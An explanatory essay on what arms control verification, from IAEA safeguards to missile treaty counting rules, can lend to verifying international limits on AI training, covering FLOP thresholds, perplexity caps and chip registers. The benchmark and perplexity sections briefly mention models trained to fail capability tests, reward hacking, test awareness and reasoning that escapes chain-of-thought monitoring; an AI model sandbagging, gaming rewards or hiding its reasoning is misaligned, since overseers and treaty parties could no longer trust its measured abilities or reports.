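# Arms control verification and what it can lend to agreements on AI

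## What does treaty verification do, and what would it have to check for AI?

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. For about sixty years, states have used inspectors, satellites, seismometers and extensive paperwork to verify agreements covering nuclear material, missiles, chemical plants and underground explosions. Researchers, and more recently some AI companies, want to know whether the same methods could verify an agreement limiting the training or use of powerful AI models. No international treaty limiting AI development appears to be in force, so all schemes for verifying one are still proposals.

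A government that agrees to limit its weapons runs the risk that a rival will sign the same treaty and then cheat. Verification deters some cheating by creating a good chance of exposure. When deterrence fails, it should reveal the violation early enough for the other parties to respond with sanctions, leave the treaty or build weapons of their own. Verification also lets an honest party show that it is honest. Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who have worked in nuclear weapons policy, apply this point to AI in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026). They argue that the worse a technology's possible consequences are, the harder it is for governments to leave the worst case out of their planning, which is why fear of a Soviet first strike never quite left American strategy. Evidence that a rival is not racing therefore gives a government one less reason to race.

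Inspectors who verify a treaty can report that material is missing from a stock or that they were denied access to a building, but they can't enforce the treaty. Governments have to decide how to respond, and they may decide to do nothing.

### How much cheating must it catch?

No system catches every violation, and negotiators have usually aimed for "adequate" verification, which means detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. Harold Brown, then US defense secretary, defended the SALT II missile treaty in 1979 on roughly these terms. Opponents of this standard argue that tolerating small undetected violations invites larger ones, and that a government should not give up weapons if it would only probably detect cheating.

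A simple calculation supports Brown's side. If each illegally hidden missile has a one in ten chance of being found in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one of twenty that year is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A system that would probably miss any one missile can therefore still be likely to detect a hidden force big enough to change the military balance. But assuming independence is generous to Brown's side. A competent cheater hides all twenty missiles in the same way, and if the method works for one, it may well work for the rest.

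The standard also needs a definition of what counts as significant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. There is no agreed equivalent for AI.

### Civilian programs and rival arsenals

Panda and McKeon distinguish two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that states' civilian nuclear energy programs stay civilian. Its measures, called safeguards, aim for timely detection if a state diverts a significant quantity of material that could be used in weapons. In arms control verification, states that have agreed to limit their own weapons, usually rivals, judge whether what they observe of each other fits those limits. It has no standard form. Inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range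 missiles were extremely intrusive, while the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban works entirely from a distance.

Panda and McKeon complain that people writing about AI often fail to distinguish the two jobs. They are right that the bargains differ. A state under full safeguards has renounced nuclear weapons, and an international agency checks its compliance. In a missile treaty, both sides keep their arsenals, and each accepts foreign inspectors because it can send its own. An agreement on AI between the United States and China would probably mix the two. The parties would be military rivals accepting mutual limits, but private companies with millions of civilian customers would own most of the equipment.

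### Correct and complete

Most verification starts from a declaration, a party's formal report of the items, sites or activities that an agreement covers. Inspectors then have to check whether the declaration is both correct and complete.

Correctness is easier to check than completeness. If a state reports a certain weight of enriched uranium at a plant, inspectors can go there and weigh it. Checking completeness means looking for whatever the state left out, and inspectors may not know where to look. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material while it pursued a weapons program largely hidden from the inspectors. Every check on the declared material could confirm Iraq's report without revealing that program.

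Panda and McKeon note that failure to submit to inspection under safeguards is itself noncompliance, so a state cannot avoid a finding of noncompliance just by keeping inspectors out.

The table lists the main verification systems, starting with those for civilian nuclear programs. "National technical means" are a state's own satellites, sensors and other technical tools for collecting information.

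| Regime | Dates | What it limits | Means of checking | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty | Treaty in force from 1970; wider powers from 1997 | Diversion of nuclear material to weapons | Declarations, measurement of stocks, inspections, seals, cameras | In force |
| Iran nuclear deal | Agreed 2015 | Iran's uranium enrichment and stockpile | IAEA inspection and monitoring beyond ordinary safeguards | Defunct; the US left in 2018, UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
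| SALT I agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defenses | National technical means | Defunct; the US left the missile defense treaty in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | Bans US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Data exchange, on-site inspections, monitoring at factory gates | Ended after US withdrawal |
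| START I and New START | 1994–2009 and 2011–2026 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Data exchange, on-site inspections, national technical means | New START expired in February 2026 |
| Open Skies Treaty | In force from 2002 | No weapons; permits unarmed observation flights | The flights themselves | In force without the US and Russia |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Opened for signature 1996 | Bans all nuclear explosions | Worldwide seismic and other sensors | Not in force; the sensors operate |
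| Chemical Weapons Convention | In force from 1997 | Bans chemical weapons | Declarations, inspections of military sites and commercial plants | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | In force from 1975 | Bans biological weapons | No verification system | In force |

Every Soviet–American and Russian–American missile agreement in the table has ended, partly because of fixed terms, while the global treaties on nuclear material, chemical weapons and biological weapons survive. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that New START was the last nuclear arms pact between Washington and Moscow. The same report explains that China has little reason to join a successor because it has somewhat more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. When the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026,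 they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### How a large AI model is made

The AI models at issue are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers start with random weights and have the model predict each next fragment of a vast quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. Developers then train the model further on problems whose answers they can check and on examples of the behavior they want. A training run is a computation that produces or improves a model.

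The work needs AI chips, processors specialized for this kind of arithmetic. In a large run, thousands of them work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so developers mostly put them together in data centers, large buildings with high-capacity power supplies and cooling.

Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. To estimate the total, multiply the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they reach in practice, and by the running time. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format usual for training. Take 10,000 of them, working at 40% of full speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds):

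10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Training produces the model weights, a file of numbers that its owner can copy like any other file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Running a finished model, known as inference, uses the same kinds of chips as training and often happens in the same buildings, so observers can't tell which of the two a data center is doing just by seeing that it is busy.

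### Three sample rules and four things to check

An agreement on AI might cap the computation used in any one training run at some number of FLOP. It might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it widely. Or it might only require them to declare every training run above a certain size. People dispute whether FLOP is the right thing to count, but all three rules would need checking.

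The most systematic account of that checking comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND. They confine themselves to large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips in use for multiple months, and they want methods that hold up even against a state determined to hide its violations. They divide the task into four subgoals:

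- Declared models, and their outputs, came from the computations that their owners reported.
- Declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, such as an acceptable result on a safety test.
- Declared work accounts for the use of all known AI data centers.
- Nobody has a hidden data center, or a scattered collection of chips, large enough for a violation.

The first pair concerns declared activity and the second pair undeclared activity, so the old division between correctness and completeness carries over almost unchanged. The difference is that a known data center can itself contain undeclared activity, because the same chips can switch between permitted and forbidden work.

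Suppose the 10,000-chip data center is subject to a cap, and its owner declares one training run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the 90 days. The chips could have done three times as much computation in that time. They may have spent the rest of it serving customers, sitting idle, or doing a second training run that nobody declared. An inspector who only counts the chips cannot tell which of these happened. The inspector would also need some record of what the chips did, and the owner will not want to hand over one that exposes the company's code or weights.

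Under a mandatory testing rule, a developer could submit a harmless model for the test and release a different one, so inspectors would have to confirm that the tested weights match the deployed weights as well as confirm the score. Baker and colleagues argue that much of the problem is the same whatever the rule, since inspectors must establish which models, data and code were really used and then run the desired tests on them. The duty to declare large runs depends more than the other two rules on finding undeclared activity, because a developer breaks it by not reporting a run.

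To catch a violation of an AI treaty in time, verification would probably have to detect the training run while it is still going. A cheater on a missile treaty may need dozens of missiles to gain an advantage, and each is another chance of discovery, whereas one successful training run might be enough. The run would last months and occupy thousands of chips, and its power use and many employees could reveal it. After it ends, the weights fit on storage media that a person can carry.

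Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify such rules through six largely independent layers of evidence. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices that would tap the network between chips or measure things like power draw. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They say they found a plausible way around every implementation obstacle they identified, but many of the devices do not yet exist or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them. They expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of those layers unclear.

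The paper also concedes that a perfectly verified rule may still be a poor one. Proving that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train does not prove that the model is safe. A carelessly designed verification system could also leak trade secrets or concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. Panda and McKeon think the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is troubled in other respects, but they expect the main obstacles to be political, as they were with nuclear weapons.

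### The political setting in late 2026

The leading AI companies began calling for restraint in the autumn of 2026. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), which questions whether the industry should police itself. By the end of November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Governments have agreed to much less. At a Washington summit in September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for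 communication about AI incidents. The White House's official text calls the subject "Super Intelligence", while Beijing's calls it AI, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). President Trump has also said that he does not want to work with President Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they did not discuss what the minimum would be. At the same gathering, Xi urged coordination on safety and Trump spoke against global regulation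 of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). None of these understandings limits training or deployment, so an inspector would not yet have anything to check.

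## What should an AI agreement count?

Before anyone can check a limit on AI, negotiators have to decide what to limit. Nuclear negotiators faced the same choice. They feared warheads most, but for years their treaties limited proxies, observable things such as missile silos that stood in for the warheads. They used proxies because a warhead is roughly the size of a person and a crew can move it by truck or keep it in a bunker, while a silo takes many months to build and then stays where it is. The treaties' counting rules fixed how much each proxy counted toward the limit.

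### How the missile treaties counted

The offensive half of SALT I, a five-year interim agreement signed in 1972, counted launchers, meaning silos on land and missile tubes on submarines. Satellites could photograph both. The agreement froze silos at the number already built or under construction and capped the tubes, but it did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

Both sides used that freedom. In 1970, the United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. By the mid-1970s, 550 of its silos held missiles with three warheads each, or 1,650 warheads in all. The navy refitted 31 submarines, each with 16 launch tubes, for a missile that usually carried about ten warheads. That put roughly 5,000 warheads in 496 tubes. The Soviet Union followed, and by the early 1980s its 308 largest silos could hold about 3,000 warheads.

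The American program began before SALT I, so the launcher cap did not cause all of this growth. But with launchers frozen, putting more warheads on each missile was the obvious legal way to increase striking power. It also made the missiles more tempting targets, since an attacker could destroy ten warheads by hitting one silo.

SALT II, signed in 1979, set rules for counting multiple-warhead missiles without anyone having to look inside them. Each side could watch the other's flight tests and see how many warheads a missile released. If either side had ever tested a type of missile with several independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. A similar rule covered launchers. At two Soviet bases in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, some silos held single-warhead missiles but looked too much like silos for multiple-warhead missiles, so Moscow agreed to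 count all 180 as multiple-warhead launchers. The rules were meant to overcount, so that ambiguity about a weapon counted against its owner. The US Senate never approved the treaty, though both governments said they would respect its limits.

Aircraft needed a different approach, because the same airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a patrol plane. SALT II relied on "functionally related observable differences", which are visible features that affect whether an aircraft can do the job the treaty limits. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers built on a heavy bomber's airframe, and they stayed outside the limits on condition that such features showed they could not bomb. Other visible differences don't affect what an aircraft can do. For example, the United States added a curved fairing at the wing roots of the B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that satellites could identify them.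 Such a marker helps an honest owner show which aircraft carry the missiles, but a cheater can leave it off.

START I, signed in 1991, counted each missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads: ten for the Soviet SS-18, eight for the American Trident II, three for the Minuteman III. Multiplying these numbers by the number of deployed missiles gave most of each side's total, which could not exceed 6,000. The rule was simple, but the count became less accurate as the United States took warheads off its missiles and stopped using some launchers that still counted. In July 2009 the United States had 5,916 warheads under the treaty's rules but had deployed only about 2,000.

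New START, which replaced it in 2011, counted the warheads on each deployed missile, because inspectors could visit and check a sample. For aircraft it still used an assigned number, counting each heavy bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Sixty bombers with room for 16 weapons each counted as 60 warheads but could carry 960. The 900 uncounted weapons equal 58% of the treaty's limit of 1,550.

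Both governments had reasons to accept this. Neither kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers in peacetime, so counting what was on board, as the treaty did for missiles, would have given zero. Counting the weapons in storage would have meant opening the bunkers to foreign inspectors. Negotiators had also been lenient toward bombers since START I because a bomber takes hours to reach its target and can turn back, which makes it a poor weapon for a surprise attack. Both air forces had aircraft that could carry a dozen weapons or more, so both benefited from the undercounting.

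### Training FLOP

The unit that an AI agreement counts should pass three tests. Other parties must be able to observe it, it should rise and fall with the danger, and a developer should not be able to easily change the count without changing the danger. Launchers did well on the first test but badly on the other two.

Most draft agreements that name a number use training FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. The strictest threshold is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other three are in a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Some of these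 proposals also limit hardware speed. For scale, 10,000 H100 chips running at full speed can perform about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No threshold given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
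| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

Agreements based on these numbers would differ greatly. The 10,000-chip data center from the earlier example performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in practice. It would reach the lowest monitoring level in about 42 minutes and the lowest prohibition level in about three days, but it would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

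Scher and colleagues set their levels low because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and they think guessing too high would be far worse than guessing too low. Several capable models are already just above the level at which training would be prohibited, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues also propose restrictions on research because they expect better algorithms to make models trained at the permitted scale more capable.

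Recent disclosures from Anthropic suggest that the higher thresholds would miss many models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosures, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less. A prohibition at 10²⁷ would have stopped none of those. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold at 10²⁶, and Anthropic has been asking for 10²⁵ since June. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ in any single run.

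FLOP is also hard to observe, because inspectors have to reconstruct it from chip counts and records of use. The parties would also have to agree on which computation counts as part of a training run. A developer can use enormous amounts of computation on experiments, or on having one model write training material for another, and a narrow definition would leave out both. FLOP's advantage is that a developer can estimate the total before training starts, so a rule can forbid a run in advance.

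### Benchmark scores

Limiting what a model can do seems more direct. Benchmarks are standard sets of problems for measuring that, but they stop distinguishing between models once scores approach the maximum, so a ten-year treaty would have to keep replacing them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%, as Understanding AI points out. Companies have mostly stopped reporting MMLU scores.

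Composite indexes that pool many benchmarks stay useful longer than single benchmarks. But a model can be scored only after it has been trained, when its weights already exist and can be stolen. A developer under a cap would also want low scores, and could train its model to fail the tests. Kaplan thinks cheating this way would hurt a company, because it would have to either sell a worse product or lie to its auditors, according to 机器之心. That is a fair point about companies with customers, but a government program that never sells its model has less to lose by lying.

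### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers track a different measure, how well their models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for this measure because the main source of AI's abilities, in his view, is the single process of training a model to predict a vast body of text.

Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model. Take three successive fragments, and suppose the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The logarithm of perplexity is the average surprise:

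−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.77

The model's perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, so it was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, whose logarithm is 0. Developers also call the logarithm of perplexity "loss", and "pretraining loss" is its value after the text-prediction stage of training.

OpenAI's published figures for its own models on the logarithmic scale fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and to 0.732 for a model it had not released. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The top of that range is about as far below the unreleased model as that model is below Astra. Developers would promise not to cross a common limit, "based on perplexity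 and other measurements", until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The essay named neither a first limit nor a starting date (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Perplexity is attractive as a unit because it puts broad ability into one number, it does not hit a ceiling as MMLU did, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that it is an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's figures in return, but he has three objections to using it as a limit.

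The measure misses everything that happens after pretraining, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. On an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers from the same curve that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training. Pachocki had listed this gap among the weaknesses of his idea.

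Kaplan also objects that developers could make their pretraining loss worse while giving up very little. They could alter how training winds down, or add a second objective alongside prediction, and recover the lost ability later. Customers don't choose models by pretraining loss, so a worse figure wouldn't hurt sales. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a cruder example. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but might still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that, but to catch subtler tricks they would have to read the training code and data, and in some cases it may be unclear whether a change is a trick at all.

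Kaplan's last objection is that if a rule caps pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks is the more dangerous direction. A veteran of SALT I would recognize this shift of effort to what the rule leaves uncapped. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores by illegitimate means, and more intense training makes the problem worse. Kaplan has some evidence that larger base models behave better. In automated audits of four Claude models, where a lower score means less misbehavior, scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But Kaplan calls this preliminary, and the largest model was also the most aware that it might be in a test. He also concedes OpenAI's point that models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

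Comparing companies is also a problem, because models divide text into fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a word has a total surprise of 1.2, the average is 1.2 per token for a model that treats it as one token and 0.6 for a model that splits it in two. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic would therefore reach a naive limit sooner. This looks fixable, for example by averaging over characters on a shared set of texts, and OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment was not hard.

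Even in a fair comparison, perplexity is an imperfect guide to ability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models does not always get the better perplexity score, because a model that becomes more confident must also become sufficiently more accurate for its score to improve.

Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would do some good if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would slow development and companies could amend the standard as its faults appeared. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, and could use them all at once if it lapsed. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track other things, including ability after all training and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies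 with employee-like access. That could work for companies that cooperate, but perplexity cannot be measured from outside, so a rival government would need the model, or trustworthy access to it, to check any figure.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count research effort instead. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing, an auditor would verify the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to make models more capable. In their example company, that share starts at 64%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway progress in AI by about a year. This measure covers reinforcement learning and experiments, but a company could label capability research as safety work. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare the cap with a rule that developers use only older models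 for AI research. They rate the cap as similar or slightly better, and would combine the two if that were politically feasible.

### Chips and power

Chips are the closest thing in AI to launchers. They are physical and expensive, and an inspector can count them without seeing any code. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices. At 40% of full speed, that many chips would need almost five years to reach the proposal's prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP.

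But a chip count doesn't show what the chips are doing, and it depends on how the agreement defines a chip. The definition caused trouble in 2022, when the United States restricted exports of chips that combined high processing power with links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had slower links but the same arithmetic speed as the restricted A100. The US government dropped the link-speed test a year later.

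Electric power is easier to observe from a distance and useful as a cross-check. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. But some cryptocurrency mines and factories have the same power draw. A fixed power limit would also permit more training every year, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

The nearest equivalent of a functionally related observable difference would probably be a data center's network. Training one model across thousands of chips requires very fast connections, while serving customers can be done with much slower ones. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined restrict fast connections. A site without them might count for less, as a bomber did. But inspectors would have to go inside to check, and an owner could add faster links later. Reinforcement learning also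 weakens the distinction, because much of it consists of running the model to produce practice attempts, which a site built to serve customers can do well.

Negotiators could also borrow START I's method and count each site as if its chips did as much training as they could. The 10,000-chip data center would then count for about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, even if it was used all year only to answer customers' questions. The superpowers could tolerate that kind of overcounting because silos had no civilian use. AI companies would use up their allowance on the chips that earn their revenue, so they would have a strong incentive to show inspectors what the chips had actually done.

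## Can AI chips be accounted for like nuclear material?

An agreement that limited AI chips, or used them to estimate training FLOP, would need a count that rival governments could trust. The nearest model is material accountancy, which compares the recorded stock of a material with the measured stock. The IAEA has inspected nuclear material in the field since 1962, and in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

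### How the IAEA keeps its accounts

Plant operators do most of the work, following steps that the IAEA (2022) describes in its *Safeguards Glossary*. An operator divides the plant into material balance areas, zones drawn so that staff can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays. If a process is commercially secret, the state can ask for a special area around it, and inspectors then measure what goes in and comes out. Staff record every transfer. At intervals, usually once a year, they take a physical inventory, listing and measuring everything on hand. A national authority collects these records and sends the IAEA reports on changes in stock, a list of the inventory, and a balance for the period:

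material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 960 kg and ends with a measured 535 kg, leaving 5 kg unaccounted for. Errors in weighing and chemical analysis, or powder and liquid stuck inside equipment, could explain the gap, so it doesn't prove theft. The operator, the national authority and the IAEA each compare the missing amount with the uncertainty they expect from the measurements.

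IAEA inspectors must also verify that the reports are true. They compare them with the plant's own records, sort the stock into groups of similar items, and check a random sample from each group. They count and weigh items, measure radiation, and send small quantities to a laboratory. The agency chooses a sample large enough to give it the chance it wants of catching a diversion. An operator might try to hide one by putting a dummy fuel assembly in place of a real one, falsifying shipping records, or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the visit. Seals and cameras help cover the time between visits.

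The agency also needs to decide how large a loss matters. It calls this threshold a significant quantity and sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These amounts allow for manufacturing losses, so a finished bomb could contain less.

How quickly inspectors must notice a loss depends on "conversion time", the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants and practiced with dummy material.

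| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

The time taken to detect a diversion of nuclear material should roughly match the time needed to turn that material into bomb parts, according to IAEA guidance quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The agency's traditional detection goals were one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside spent fuel, three months for spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is looser than the guidance suggests, because a state that took plutonium metal could have bomb parts about three weeks before the month was up.

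### The trouble with large plants

Accountancy works worst at plants that process large amounts of material in bulk. Reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel to extract its plutonium, are the standard example. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% in such a plant's material balance. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

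The 80 kg is one standard deviation, so a loss has to be larger than that for inspectors to detect it reliably. For a 95% chance of detection and only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or about 260 kg. By the agency's own measure, that is enough for more than 30 bombs.

Closing the balance more often helps, because the same 1% of one month's plutonium is less than 7 kg. But if an instrument always reads slightly high, its errors add up from month to month instead of canceling out, and someone who removes a little each month can hide the total in those errors. So the agency doesn't rely on the balance alone at such plants.

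The problem largely disappears for stocks of separate, countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. The IAEA expects material unaccounted for to be zero in those areas and treats any other result as a mistake or worse. AI chips are also countable items, so small fractions of the stock can't be lost in processing equipment as bulk nuclear material can.

Safeguards on declared material have a good record. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023), who was later lead author of the RAND paper, found no known case of a state diverting a significant quantity from a plant under full safeguards. Iraq planned to do so after it invaded Kuwait, but dropped the plan when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. Deterrence probably helps explain this record. Another reason is that states seeking a bomb could build undeclared plants instead.

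### A register of chips

Baker sketches how the same kind of accounting could work for chips, to show what is possible rather than to recommend a policy. States would make sure every advanced AI chip on their territory had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number that is hard to fake. They would report each chip's number, specifications and location to an international organization, and update the entry when the chip moved. They would also report the machines that make the chips. Data-center-quality chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, warehouses and destruction plants, or in transit between them for a limited time.

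Each data center could then account for its chips much as a nuclear plant accounts for its material. If it starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 600 and sends away 450, inspectors should find 10,150, and the serial numbers should match.

Baker then lists the ways a state could obtain chips outside the system and pairs each with checks, most of them adapted from nuclear treaties.

| Way around the register | Proposed checks |
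|---|---|
| Make more chips than the factory reports | Instruments on the machines, records of materials bought, monitoring at factory gates |
| Run unreported machines in a known factory | Searches for extra machines, comparison of the building with its declared layout, purchase records |
| Build a secret factory | Satellites, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspicious sites |
| Remove chips from a data center or warehouse | Random checks of serial numbers, cameras |
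| Divert a shipment | Cameras in transit, random checks at the destination |
| Pretend to destroy chips | Inspectors and cameras at the destruction, or a waiting period until the chips are obsolete |

Some details address tricks familiar from nuclear plants. Warehouse staff might claim that they had just shipped whichever chips the inspectors asked to see, so Baker would require sites to keep chips for a minimum period. Inspectors would also watch the exits during a visit, in case staff moved chips into rooms the inspectors had already searched or would never see. They would count the chips in a server room as well as look up chosen serial numbers, because a lookup can reveal a missing registered chip but not an extra one.

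Baker counts at least five layers of defense against operators keeping large numbers of chips at undeclared sites, and tentatively considers the system highly reliable. That seems optimistic for an untried system. Several layers rely on the same serial numbers. If an operator can copy a number onto another chip, the register will look complete while the original chip is used elsewhere. Baker acknowledges that checking hardware for tampering without exposing the owner's secrets still needs research.

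### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. If M of the N registered chips are missing, a single random check has a chance of M/N of landing on a missing one. The chance that k checks in a row all miss is (1 − M/N)ᵏ. Setting this equal to 1 − p, where p is the chance of detection that inspectors want, and solving for k gives the number of checks in one round. Baker multiplies by the number of rounds in a year:

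n = F · ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Here n is the number of checks a year, F the number of rounds a year, p the desired chance of detection in each round, M the number of missing chips that would count as a serious violation, and N the number of chips in the register. Negotiators would have to choose M, which corresponds to the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards.

For N, Koopmanschap and Barten give a world stock of 20.2 million AI chips, based on data from the research organization Epoch AI. This figure appears to be in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents are about a quarter of the world total. The physical chips in Epoch AI's sales table happen to add up to a similar number, about 20.7 million by early in the fourth quarter of 2025. So 20.2 million is a reasonable estimate of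 the number of physical chips at that time, although the stock has grown since.

With p at 90%, the formula gives these results:

| Missing chips (M) | Checks with one round a year | Checks with monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 460 | about 5,600 |
| 10,000 | about 4,650 | about 55,800 |
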